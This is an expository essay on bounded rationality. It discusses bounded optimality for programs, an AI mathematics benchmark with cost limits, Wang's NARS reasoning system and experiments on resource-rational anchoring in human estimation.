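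Bounded optimality applies to a program, and a good program can still give some unreasonable answers, just as a good method can under Simon's procedural rationality. Suppose a sorter has too little memory to recognise every style of handwriting, so the best program always reads one rare style of 7 as a 1. Another program that fits in the same memory could read that 7, but would misread more common digits. A competent reader with as much time would still reject the best program's "1".

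The ranking of the programs does not depend on anyone having designed them, so someone who prefers the excuse reading cannot explain all these verdicts as judgments of the engineer. An engineer would deserve criticism for installing the slow classifier alone, which sorts only 19% of letters correctly, but not for installing the best sequence. If a learning algorithm had produced both programs, "quick, then medium" would still sort 72% of the letters, and its owner would still have a reason to use it.

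### Allowing for a faster machine

A tiny change to the hardware can affect which program is strictly best, much as a small saving in running time might let one more classifier finish. Computer scientists deal with similar details in ordinary programs by ignoring constant factors. They care much more about whether the time to sort n items grows like n² or n log n than about whether one version takes twice as long as another.

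Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. Let kM be a machine k times as fast as M, and let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value program l achieves in any environment of complexity n. A program l meets the standard if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

So if l runs on a machine k times as fast, its worst result must be at least as good as any rival's worst result on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. The same k must work for every rival and every large n. Programs that are optimal in the ordinary sense, meaning that their worst-case running time is within a constant factor of the best possible, are a special case.

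The definition makes the machine k times faster instead of giving the program k times as long. The two are equivalent in ordinary complexity theory, but they differ here because the programs control their own running time and the next letter arrives whether or not the machine has answered.

A more relaxed standard makes it possible to build one program for many deadlines. Russell and Subramanian adapt a method from Russell and Zilberstein that runs the best program for each of a series of doubling deadlines, in order. With the three classifiers, the best choices for deadlines of one, two, four and eight seconds are quick, quick, medium and slow. On the original machine, this sequence produces the quick answer after one second, the medium answer after five and the slow answer after thirteen. It would sort 70.5% of letters correctly under the unpredictable deadline, compared with 72% for the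 best sequence.

On a machine four times as fast, the program has the medium answer after 1.25 seconds and the slow answer after 3.25. At every moment, its answer is at least as accurate as the best one the original machine could have produced by then, even if the original machine had been given the deadline in advance. The same program therefore works whether letters arrive regularly or irregularly, and nobody has to know the pattern in advance.

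This guarantee is much weaker. A post office that owns the slower machine learns only that the program would be good enough on a machine k times faster. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous, but the definition doesn't limit k.

### What the standard depends on

Bounded optimality requires somebody to choose the environments and their probabilities, and the same program can be optimal under one choice but not under another. "Quick, then medium" was best when the deadline could fall anywhere within ten seconds. If letters instead arrive every 3.5 seconds, it sorts 70% of them correctly, while the medium classifier alone sorts 85% correctly. If they arrive every ten seconds, it sorts 85% correctly and the slow classifier sorts 95%.

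A post office can partly answer this worry by measuring its letters, although it must still decide whether to include the Christmas rush. There may be no obvious set of environments for judging a more general reasoner. A person's habits of thought could be excellent for the problems she meets at work, mediocre for all the problems her colleagues meet, and terrible for problems designed to defeat them. This is a form of the charge, which Thorstad discusses, that theories of bounded rationality depend too much on context. The mail sorter shows that this dependence can be harmless when the purpose of the judgement settles the context, but not that the purpose always settles it.

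The post office also chooses the machine. If it could install a faster chip for a few pounds, even the best program for the old chip might be an unreasonable way to sort letters.

Even after these choices, the best program may be very hard to find. A set of 40 networks allows about a trillion sequences in order of increasing accuracy. Russell and Subramanian avoid checking them all by filling in a table of the best result for each possible last network and finishing time, which takes on the order of 1.3 million steps. This method works because the program can only be a sequence of ready-made procedures. If any program that fits in eight megabytes of memory is allowed, the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. They have not found the best one for chess, and they accept that strict bounded optimality is probably a difficult goal for larger classes of programs.

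They offer some help when designers have to learn the classifiers and their accuracies from examples. Suppose each learned classifier is at most 2 percentage points less accurate than the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of accuracy is off by at most 1 point. The sequence that looks best will then be at most 2 + (2 × 1) = 4 points worse than the actual best. The designer still needs a way to search the sequences.

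The designer is also a bounded reasoner. The best program for a given machine and set of environments is fixed, but a designer who has to deliver the sorter by Friday may reasonably choose another one.

### Open problems with a $300 limit

Researchers who compare AI systems face a similar choice of limits. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of the same name from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős that nobody had settled by August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture and must stop after spending $300 on computing or working for 72 hours.

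Checking a proof does not involve the budget. A program called Comparator tests whether the proof follows from the permitted axioms and establishes exactly the required statement. A proof that passes after $10,000 of computing is as valid as one that passes after $10. (People still have to make sure that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture.)

The score depends partly on the budget. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures within the limits, for a score of 3%. The other four systems Epoch AI ran settled none. Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247.

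During the same run Astra also disproved problem 1, which Erdős first asked in 1931. The problem concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which different selections of numbers always have different totals. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's disproof passed the checker but cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it towards the score.

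Astra could spend more than $300 because OpenAI had not yet published its prices, and Epoch AI's software used a cheaper model's prices instead. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the costs afterwards. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because when Astra had actually spent $300, its budget display still showed about $140 left, and it might have planned its work differently with an accurate display. Likewise, stopping a mail sorter after five seconds when it was designed for a ten-second deadline would be a poor test of how well it could do if designed for five.

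In real-time systems terminology, the $300 limit is a firm deadline for the score. A proof that comes after the limit adds nothing to the score, though mathematicians may value the proof just as much.

Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, in which Astra settled five of the conjectures at least once. The table shows how many attempts on each problem had succeeded by a given level of spending, based on the costs that Adamczewski and Bloom report.

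| Spending per attempt | Problem 74 (6 attempts) | Problem 126 (4) | Problem 548 (3) | Problem 1 (4) | Problem 571 (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $200 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $300 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $500 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $1,500 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each column is only a rough performance profile, because the attempts did not all have the same budget and a system with a $100 limit might work differently from one that has spent the first $100 of $1,500. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, so "five out of 68" and "two out of 68" reflect very different amounts of spending.

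A system that runs out of money may still have found a correct argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from a known result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A system could find a correct proof for $50 and still score zero because translating it into Lean would cost $500.

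The test is good evidence that people use both a fixed standard and a resource-limited one, for different purposes. A mathematician who wants to know whether Erdős was right about problem 1 needs the proof, while someone choosing between AI systems needs to know what each can do for the same money. The test gives less support to the idea that a single answer can be both reasonable and incorrect, because its resource-limited standard applies to the system as a whole, and a sensible guess that a conjecture is false earns no credit.

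By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI lists solutions from its official runs separately from those found in its other attempts or by outsiders, and counts only the official runs towards a score.

Future systems could learn these published proofs from their training data, which affects how their scores should be read. Every system Epoch AI had tested by then had training data that ended before anyone solved any of the problems. For later systems, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before their training data ends and compare all systems on the rest. A fair comparison therefore has to hold knowledge fixed as well as money and time, even though a proof copied from the training data would still be valid.

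## A reasoning program that answers the same question differently at different times

The designers of the mail sorter could find out which bin each letter belonged in, how accurate each classifier was and how often letters arrived. Wang, who set out the usual steps from specification to algorithm to program, has worked since the 1980s on NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), a program for situations in which nobody knows such things in advance. Users give NARS information and ask it questions in a formal language, and it may answer "yes" to a question in the morning and "no" to the same question in the afternoon. Wang argues that what NARS does with a question is not computation. If he is right, judging its answers by a fixed standard of correct computation may seem pointless.

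### Insufficient knowledge and resources

*Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (Wang, 1995) defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system is finite, so its memory and processing power have fixed limits. It works in real time, meaning every task comes with some time pressure. It is also open, because users can tell it or ask it anything its language can express, even if this contradicts what they told it before.

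A chess program that plays against the clock is finite and works in real time, but it isn't open, since it accepts only chess positions. Wang says that when a conventional program runs out of knowledge or resources, it usually rejects the task or needs a person to step in. NARS has to keep working when its memory is full, when a question arrives while it is busy with another, and when nothing in its memory settles the question.

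"Non-axiomatic" means that new evidence can change any of NARS's beliefs about its environment, whereas someone reasoning from the axioms of geometry never expects an observation to overturn them. NARS adapts by using past experience as a guide to the future, though the future may differ from the past.

Wang thinks an algorithm is usually the better choice when a programmer has one for the problem and the computer has time to run it, because it guarantees a correct solution. NARS is for problems where the programmer has no algorithm or the computer doesn't have time to run it.

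### Three successes in four trials

Suppose a clinic uses NARS to keep track of whether a new cream relieves a rash. The first four patients try it and three get relief. NARS summarises this evidence with two numbers. Let w be the total amount of evidence, here the number of patients, and w⁺ the amount that is positive:

Frequency = w⁺/w

Confidence = w/(w + k)

The constant k sets how much further evidence counts as the near future. The frequency is 3/4 = 0.75. If k is 1, the confidence is 4/5 = 0.80, which means today's evidence will make up that share of the total once one more patient has tried the cream.

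Sixteen more patients then try it, and only five of them get relief. The total is now eight successes in 20 trials.

| Evidence | Frequency | Confidence | Possible frequency after one more trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 4 trials | 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 8 successes in 20 trials | 0.40 | 20/21 ≈ 0.95 | 0.38 to 0.43 |

The first range is entirely above one half, and the second is entirely below it. A clinic that used these figures would have predicted relief for the fifth patient but no relief for the twenty-first.

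Wang states explicitly that confidence measures only how hard it is for new evidence to change the frequency, so a confidence of 0.80 does not mean that the frequency of 0.75 has an 80% chance of being right. One more patient could change the frequency of 0.75 by as much as 0.15, but could change the frequency of 0.40 by less than 0.03.

He also allows k to be any positive number. With k set to 4, the first four trials would give a confidence of only 0.5, and the range after four more trials would run from 0.375 to 0.875, which includes one half. So a more cautious version of NARS could make no prediction for the fifth patient from the same evidence. Neither version would be wrong, just as two mathematicians in the 1920s could reasonably have differed in how confident they were in Pólya's conjecture.

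The clinic's example counts only cases, but NARS also counts shared properties as evidence. A low frequency for "penguins are birds" would mean that penguins lack some properties in NARS's concept of a bird, such as flying, not that few penguins are birds. Similarly, "cats are dogs" can have a frequency above zero because cats and dogs share some properties. Anyone checking NARS's answers against the world therefore has to know what the numbers measure.

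### What NARS calls truth

Wang calls the pair of numbers the statement's truth value. So "The cream relieves the rash" has one truth value after four patients and another after 20, which sounds like the strong reading.

Wang defines truth by the evidence in the system's experience. He argues that if a statement were true only when it agreed with reality, an open system could never assign a truth value to any statement, because future evidence might always count against it. But this argument shows only that NARS can never be certain whether a statement agrees with reality. The fifth patient will either get relief or not, even though the clinic has to wait to find out.

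The two truth values do not contradict each other either. Three out of four is still 0.75 after the other 16 patients have tried the cream. The values are answers to different questions, one about the evidence from four patients and the other about the evidence from 20.

The question of how often the cream works in general has at most one correct answer. A defender of the strong reading might say that the clinic was asking this single question and that both answers to it are correct. Wang denies that an open system can make sense of a real or objective probability behind its frequencies. If he is right that no such figure exists, perhaps because the rash keeps changing, then the general question has no correct answer. If the figure does exist, at most one of the two answers matches it.

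In a footnote, Wang recognises two points of view. An observer can see that somebody strongly believes a false statement. Inside the system, belief and truth both depend on the available evidence, so "I strongly believe this, but it is false" makes no sense. People cannot call a particular current belief of theirs mistaken either, but they can say this of a belief they held last week. Likewise, after 20 patients, the clinic can see that its prediction for the fifth was wrong.

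In *Rigid Flexibility*, a draft of his book on NARS, Wang (2004) counts a conclusion as valid if it agrees with the available evidence. He uses this standard because NARS cannot meet the one in traditional logic when it predicts the future. Traditional logic calls a rule of inference valid if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Wang's sense of "valid" is close to what a defender of two standards means by "reasonable". The prediction of relief for the fifth patient was valid in this sense when the clinic made it, whatever happened to the patient.

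### How NARS shares out its time

The clinic's two predictions differed because it learned something in between. NARS can change its answer even without new information, because it doesn't have time to consult everything in its memory.

Most real-time systems give each task a deadline. Wang gives three reasons for not doing this. Users don't know what else the system has to do, so they may set deadlines it cannot meet. The system cannot set sensible deadlines itself, because it can't predict how soon it will find an answer or how many other tasks will arrive. And under a fixed deadline, an early answer counts as no better than one that comes just in time, and a slightly late one counts as worthless.

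NARS instead gives each task a priority between 0 and 1 and divides its time in proportion. A task with a priority of 0.8 gets twice as much time as one with a priority of 0.4, but the number of seconds each gets also depends on what else is in the queue.

Priorities also decay. Each task has a durability, d, between 0 and 1, and after a fixed period its priority falls from u to ud. If nothing else changed it, the priority after t periods would be u × dᵗ, and the total share of time the task could receive over its life would be −u/ln d.

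Suppose a nurse asks an urgent question with a priority of 0.9 and a durability of 0.5, while a researcher asks a long-term one with a priority of 0.3 and a durability of 0.9. At first the nurse's question gets three times as much time. The researcher's question overtakes it after about two periods, and its lifetime claim is more than twice as large:

Nurse: −0.9/ln 0.5 ≈ 1.3

Researcher: −0.3/ln 0.9 ≈ 2.8

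NARS adjusts both numbers after every step. When it finds a good answer, it lowers the question's priority to give other tasks more time. It reports the answer at once but usually keeps the question open, and it reports any better answer it finds later. When the queue is full, it drops the tasks with the lowest priority, some of which may never have received an answer.

While working on a question, NARS may create two smaller ones, and answering the first may be enough to settle the original. NARS can keep working on the second even after dropping the original, because the result may help with a similar question later. This is one reason NARS usually answers a question faster the second time it is asked.

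### Shallow and deep answers

Wang relates the difference between quick and considered answers to how busy NARS is. When many other tasks have higher priorities, NARS processes a question only briefly and finds what he calls a "shallow" answer. When it has little else to do, it can find a "deep" one.

Suppose the clinic's question has a priority of 0.5. On a quiet afternoon, the only other task also has a priority of 0.5, so the question gets, on average, 50 of the next 100 steps. On a busy morning, there are nine other tasks, each with a priority of 0.9, so the question's expected share is 0.5/(0.5 + 8.1), or about six of the next 100 steps.

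Each step combines the question with one belief from memory, which NARS picks at random, favouring beliefs with higher priorities. It might, for example, have stored the clinic's evidence as two separate beliefs, one from the first four patients and one from the other 16, and have found only the first and reported that the cream probably works. If each step has a one in 20 chance of picking the second belief, the chance that NARS has found it is 26% after six steps and 92% after 50. Once it pools the evidence from both beliefs, the frequency drops to 0.40 and the answer changes.

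NARS could therefore answer "yes" on the busy morning and "no" on the quiet afternoon, with the same two beliefs in its memory both times. The afternoon answer is better because NARS had more time, much as Protos would have reached a different diagnosis if it could have finished its analysis immediately.

The example also shows that defining truth by evidence still leaves a fixed standard. The evidence in memory supported a frequency of 0.40 both times, so by that standard the morning's 0.75 was already incorrect when NARS reported it. A competent reasoner limited to six steps might well have answered 0.75 too. Wang accepts that NARS usually bases a truth value on only part of its experience, because it ignores some of the rest for lack of time and forgets some for lack of memory.

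### Why Wang denies that NARS computes its answers

Computer scientists usually define computation with the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine starts in a fixed state, reads its input, changes state step by step and stops in a final state with an output. Wang argues that almost none of this applies to how NARS handles a question.

NARS has no fixed starting point, because a question can arrive at any moment, and the program's memory may contain almost anything at that time. It has no final state either. After NARS reports an answer, neither the program nor its designer can usually predict whether a better one will follow. An ordinary program's output either solves the problem or does not, whereas NARS compares candidate answers and keeps the best so far, so answers can be better or worse solutions. NARS also has no general method for a whole class of problems.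 It may do well on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same.

Wang calls this case-by-case problem solving, in contrast to algorithmic problem solving, which uses one method for every instance. Wang treats even two occurrences of the same instance as separate cases. NARS might sort the list [3, 2, 4, 1] one way today and another way tomorrow, depending on which beliefs it uses and in what order.

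NARS is a computer program, but Wang argues that it doesn't follow an algorithm to answer a question. It contains algorithms for tasks such as drawing a conclusion from two beliefs or deciding what to delete, but none of them takes the user's question as input and lays out the steps to an answer. NARS works out those steps as it runs. Wang adds in his thesis that a system doesn't always share the properties of the system it runs on. For example, computer hardware uses binary numbers, but a computer can still handle decimals.

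He therefore describes NARS on three scales.

| Scale | Input | Output | Computation, according to Wang? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of reasoning | The memory before the step | The memory after the step | Yes |
| One task | The question | The answer or answers, if any | No |
| A whole lifetime | Everything users ever told or asked it | Everything it ever reported | Yes |

A sorting program performs a computation on all three scales, because how it sorts a list does not depend on the lists it sorted before.

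### Adding memory and history to the input

The middle row of the table looks vulnerable. If the question alone doesn't determine the answer, perhaps the input left something out:

Answer = F(question, memory when asked, everything received since)

Nothing in NARS prevents this. Its lottery for choosing beliefs could use a standard method for generating numbers that only look random. Wang says that if NARS were then reset to its initial state and given exactly the same experience, it would do what it did before. F is therefore a function, in the sense that the same inputs always give the same output.

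Similarly, Wang treats anytime algorithms as ordinary algorithms once the running time is part of the input. He denies that this works for NARS, because NARS does not choose from a set of existing methods. Somebody could write down its steps and call them an algorithm only afterwards, and those steps might never occur in that order again.

That is a good reason not to call the steps an algorithm for the question, but F can still be a function, since a function can exist without anyone having written it down. Wang himself writes in his thesis that we can treat any state of NARS as the initial state and any later one as the final state, and view what happens in between as computation, with the experience of that period as the input. The initial state could be the one when the clinic asks its question, and the final state the one when NARS reports an answer. Wang calls this wider view "very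 unwieldy and unnatural", but he doesn't say it is false. His denial therefore holds only in the sense that the question by itself does not determine the answer.

His point still matters in practice. To use F to predict an answer, somebody would have to know everything in NARS's memory and everything it was about to receive, then run a copy of NARS step by step. The usual theory of how long a problem takes to solve doesn't help, because the time depends on what else NARS is processing. Its designer can't check its answers to the possible questions in advance, as the designer of a sorting program can.

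F cannot settle whether an answer is correct, which is a separate question from whether anyone can predict it. F describes the answer NARS will give, but judging correctness requires a specification of the answer it should give. If F were the specification, NARS would be correct whatever it reported, including the 0.75 on the busy morning. A schoolboy whose answers depend on his mood is hard to predict, but 7 × 8 is 56 whatever his mood. Likewise, a list of numbers has one sorted order however NARS approaches it.

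The claim that solutions come in degrees doesn't change this. A delivery route that is 5% longer than the shortest one is 5% longer no matter when NARS finds it. NARS may find a better route later, but that doesn't make the first one worse.

Wang's remarks about error rely on such a standard. Because NARS has limited memory, it has to delete beliefs that might be useful later, and it will sometimes give wrong answers. Wang says that many of its mistakes are "rational, given its working environment", and that the only way to prevent them is to limit the problems it meets. When he calls a mistake rational, he assumes that an answer can be reasonable when given and still be wrong. His position is therefore a version of the two-standard reading, although he does not present it as one.

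### A last answer that nobody can recognise

For some problems, a program is certain to reach the correct answer even though no algorithm can solve them. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program.

Wang describes a simple procedure that comes surprisingly close. He takes it from the computer scientist Peter Kugel, and Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold had each developed the underlying idea in 1965. The procedure first reports "no" and then runs the program. If the program stops, the procedure changes its report to "yes" and stops too. Its last report is always correct, because the report changes to "yes" if the program halts and stays "no" if it never does.

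A program that checks Pólya's conjecture one number at a time and stops at the first exception would work through more than 906 million numbers before stopping. Asked whether the program ever stops, the procedure would answer "no" during that time and then change to "yes". Anyone who interrupted the procedure earlier would have received a wrong answer, because the program was always going to stop.

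Another program looks for an even number among the powers of 3. It will never find one, because multiplying odd numbers always gives an odd number. Its first answer, "no", is therefore correct and never changes, but the program never marks it as final. While the first search continued, somebody who watched only the reports would see "no" in both examples and could not tell which "no" would last.

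We can tell that a "yes" is final because the procedure then stops. If we could also tell, for every program, when a "no" was final, the procedure could stop there too. It would then solve the halting problem, which Turing showed no algorithm can do.

The procedure does not support the strong reading, because calling its last report correct implies that any earlier, different report was incorrect. Its early reports can also be unreasonable. If the program consists of a single instruction to print "hello" and stop, anyone who can read it should say "yes" before running it, but the procedure still begins with "no". A guarantee about the long run gives little assurance about an early answer, as with a logical inductor's early prices.

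Wang compares NARS to these procedures because it can also revise its answers and has no final answer. But NARS lacks their guarantee. The halting procedure needs only the program itself as evidence and follows every step of it, whereas the last answer from NARS can be wrong because NARS may receive misleading evidence, lose information it was given or stop working on the question.

### When NARS acts

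The 1995 version of NARS handled only information and questions, and Wang listed the lack of knowledge about how to do things among its limitations. In a later version, he added goals, which are states the system should try to bring about, and operations, which it can carry out directly. This version can store the belief that applying the cream is usually followed by relief, with a frequency and a confidence like any other belief. Given the goal of relief, it can work backwards to the goal of applying the cream.

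An operation that serves one goal may get in the way of another, so NARS also gives each statement a desire value, which summarises how far achieving it would help with the goals NARS has considered. Under time pressure, it will not have considered all its goals. If the cream relieves the rash but reacts badly with another treatment, NARS might choose the cream before reaching the belief about the reaction.

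This makes timing more important. NARS can replace a shallow answer with a deep one an hour later, and the only harm may be a confused user, but it cannot undo an operation. The clinic would need to know whether the early choice was reasonable for the time NARS had, and whether it would have been better to wait, as Jill had to decide before treating John.

### How to show that NARS reasons badly

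Judging an answer by the knowledge and time available might seem to excuse any mistake, because the designer of NARS can always say that the program lacked the evidence or the time to answer correctly.

Some faults are still easy to identify. If NARS reported a frequency of 0.9 after three successes in four trials, it would have broken its own rule, regardless of how much other work it had to do. Counting the same evidence twice is a subtler fault. If NARS treated the first four patients as eight, the frequency would still be 0.75, but the confidence would rise from 0.80 to 0.89. After the other 16 patients, the frequency would be 11/24, or about 0.46, instead of 0.40. To prevent one form of double counting, Wang has NARS attach serial numbers to its beliefs so that it does not combine a conclusion with one of the premises it came from.

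Poor use of time is harder to show, because each question in NARS competes with all the others. A version that gave high priority to useless beliefs could follow every rule of evidence and still give worse answers. To detect this, we could give two versions the same memory, the same stream of information and questions, and the same number of steps, then compare their answers with what happened. If one version predicted the clinic's patients much better, lack of knowledge or time could not explain the other's failures.

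Wang suggests four tests of whether a system belongs to the kind he calls intelligent. They check whether its behaviour depends on its experience, whether it can forget, whether it can work under different time limits and whether it restricts what people can tell it. But a system could pass all four and still reason badly, for example by always forgetting its most useful beliefs first.

His definition of adaptation also requires that a change help the system work better in a fairly stable environment. Somebody has to judge this from results, such as how many of the system's predictions came true. So the standard for judging how well NARS reasons allows any single answer to be wrong, but it ultimately depends on the fixed standard for judging its answers.

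The comparison also depends on the environment. According to Wang, a program built for one task will do better than an adaptive one if the environment never changes, and all systems do equally badly in the long run if the environment is completely random. Between these extremes, adaptive systems do better if they adapt quickly enough. So a version of NARS that did best with one rash might do badly with another that changed every month.

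Wang acknowledges that it is hard to evaluate how well his approach would solve practical problems, because what such a system can do depends on its experience as well as its design. Two copies of NARS with different histories may give very different answers to the same question, so a single poor answer could result from poor design or just from unhelpful experience. Wang's working examples show that a computer can run a program of this kind, but not that it gives better answers than a conventional program with the same information and time.

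## People estimating numbers when both time and errors are costly

Psychologists cannot give two people identical memories, as a researcher could with two versions of NARS, so they usually compare people's answers with the correct ones. Since the 1970s they have found many systematic errors, but they disagree about whether these are failures of reasoning.

### A number from a wheel of fortune

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The number on the wheel was unrelated to the United Nations, so the two groups had no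 reason to answer differently.

Tversky and Kahneman also gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in the opposite order.

They called their explanation for both results anchoring and adjustment. People start from a number, the anchor, and move away from it as they think, but they usually stop too soon. A student who multiplied the first four numbers would have reached 1,680 in one version and 24 in the other, and then had to guess how much further to go.

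The product has one correct value, so both medians were wrong regardless of how much time the students had. It is less clear that the students reasoned badly, since few people can do seven multiplications in five seconds.

### Why the best stopping point can leave an error

*Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) likens people's adjustment of an initial estimate to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of computer methods for approximating probabilities. These methods start with a guess and repeatedly propose a random change, which they accept or reject according to a rule. If they run for long enough, they produce each possible answer about as often as the evidence warrants. The early guesses depend on the starting point, so statisticians usually discard them.

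Lieder and colleagues found that reasonably accurate decisions are possible long before this dependence wears off. If time is valuable, the best policy may be to stop while the guess still leans towards the starting point. The best number of adjustments, n, is the one that minimises

(cost per unit of error × expected error after n adjustments) + (cost per adjustment × n)

Suppose Maya has to guess how many people are in a concert hall. There are 180, and she could work that out from what she knows if she had enough time. She starts from 100, last week's attendance. Each adjustment takes two seconds and halves the gap between her guess and 180. She loses 1p for each person her guess is out by and 4p for each second she takes.

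| Adjustments | Estimate | Loss from error | Loss from time | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80p | 0p | 80p |
| 1 | 140 | 40p | 8p | 48p |
| 2 | 160 | 20p | 16p | 36p |
| 3 | 170 | 10p | 24p | 34p |
| 4 | 175 | 5p | 32p | 37p |

Maya should stop at 170, because a fourth adjustment would save 5p in error but cost 8p in time. If each second cost 8p, she should stop at 160. If time still cost 4p a second but she lost 2p for each person her estimate was out by, she should continue to 175.

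If last week's attendance had been 260, she would have adjusted down from that number and stopped at 190. Two people with the same knowledge, speed, and penalties for delay and error could therefore give different answers at the same moment, and both answers could be reasonable even though neither would be correct.

Maya cannot see the remaining gap, or she would close it at once. The model requires only that further adjustments reduce her error on average, by an amount she could have learned from experience. But if she has learned that she usually stops about ten short, she could go ten further in the same direction, which would take almost no time. Stopping at 170 is the best policy among those that adjust and then stop, but she may have other policies available.

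### Changing the price of time and of error

If people stop adjusting an estimate because time is valuable, they should adjust it less when time is more valuable and more when errors have worse consequences. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman, 2018) tested this in two online experiments.

Participants predicted when a commuter would leave on a bus. They saw ten past departure times, the timetable and the time he reached the stop, then clicked on a timeline. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. In some rounds they lost 10 points for each unit of error, in some 30 points for each second they took, and in others they faced both penalties or neither. Everyone made 20 predictions under each of the four arrangements, in random order. With both penalties, somebody who took two seconds and was off by three units would have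 earned 100 − 60 − 30 = 10 points.

In the first experiment, Lieder and colleagues gave participants no anchor but inferred one from their errors. People overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones. On average, they behaved as if they started from about 7.5 minutes and moved 41% of the way to the actual departure time. If the bus left after 20 minutes, the average prediction would have been about 12.7 minutes.

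In the second experiment, participants first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time three minutes after either the first or second scheduled bus. The table shows how far people moved from their estimated starting point towards the actual departure time.

| Penalties | Experiment 1, no anchor given | Experiment 2, anchor given |
|---|---|---|
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
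| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

Both penalties had the predicted effect. In the first experiment, the time penalty reduced the average adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, and the error penalty raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. In the second, the time penalty reduced it from 37.2% to 28.2%. The paper's table implies that the error penalty raised it from about 27% to 38%, but its text gives a smaller rise, from 31.2% to 34.2%. Tversky and Kahneman, by contrast, had reported that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring.

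These percentages do not show how far people fell short of the best possible prediction, because the departure times were partly random. Someone who always predicts 3.5 for a die roll will seem to overestimate every 1 and underestimate every 6, even though no other number would be closer on average. An ideal forecaster would also have scored below 100%. Differences between the rounds are better evidence, since participants had the same kind of information in each.

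#### What the model did not predict

People adjusted less in the second experiment than in the first under three of the four arrangements, and the model does not explain why. Lieder and colleagues suggest that high and low starting points may have cancelled out in the first experiment, or that participants took the stated time as a hint that the answer was nearby. The later stated time raised the average prediction only modestly, from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes, although the two buses in the sample timetable were 20 minutes apart.

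The rounds with only a time penalty are also hard to explain with the model. Errors carried no penalty in those rounds, so anyone who wanted points should have clicked at once without adjusting. The estimates still moved by 20% and 25%. Perhaps people dislike being wrong even without a penalty, but that explanation adds a penalty to the model that the researchers did not set.

The experiments used only two levels of each penalty, so they cannot show whether people adjust slightly less with each small increase in the time penalty, as the model predicts, or just switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating. Almost any theory on which people try harder when effort is better rewarded would predict the direction of the results, although Lieder and colleagues say that more detailed comparisons with rival models also favoured theirs.

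The samples were small. The researchers excluded some participants, mostly for misunderstanding the task, leaving 24 of 30 in the first experiment and 43 of 60 in the second. The stakes were also tiny, as a perfect prediction in the first experiment earned one cent.

### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn the idea behind the anchoring model into a general method for studying the mind. They take bounded optimality, the standard Russell and Subramanian developed for programs, and put a human brain in place of the machine. For a single decision, the best mental shortcut is the one with the highest

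expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

among all the shortcuts a brain can carry out.

Lieder and Griffiths propose that people don't have to work out how to balance time against errors before thinking, because evolution, childhood development and practice have already equipped them with good shortcuts for most decisions. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect these shortcuts to be perfect, because the processes that produced them are imperfect.

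A researcher using this method starts by describing the problem a person has to solve. She then assumes which mental operations the person can use and how much time or effort each takes, works out the best way to combine them, and compares the result with what people do. If they differ, she can revise her assumptions and try again.

One application concerns the experiment Simon reported, in which 70% of the symbols were X and people guessed X about 70% of the time instead of always. Lieder and Griffiths cite an analysis by Edward Vul and colleagues, who assume that people choose by imagining possible outcomes. Someone who imagines one outcome and guesses it will pick X about 70% of the time. Imagining only one is the best policy if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining an outcome. When more is at stake, imagining more outcomes is worth the time, and in other experiments people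 moved towards always choosing the likelier option as the reward grew.

This analysis depends heavily on which operations the researcher allows. A subject who had noticed that X was more common could have said "X" every time without imagining anything, which would have been faster and more accurate. Like Maya's option of going ten further, this easy alternative makes the observed behaviour look less sensible.

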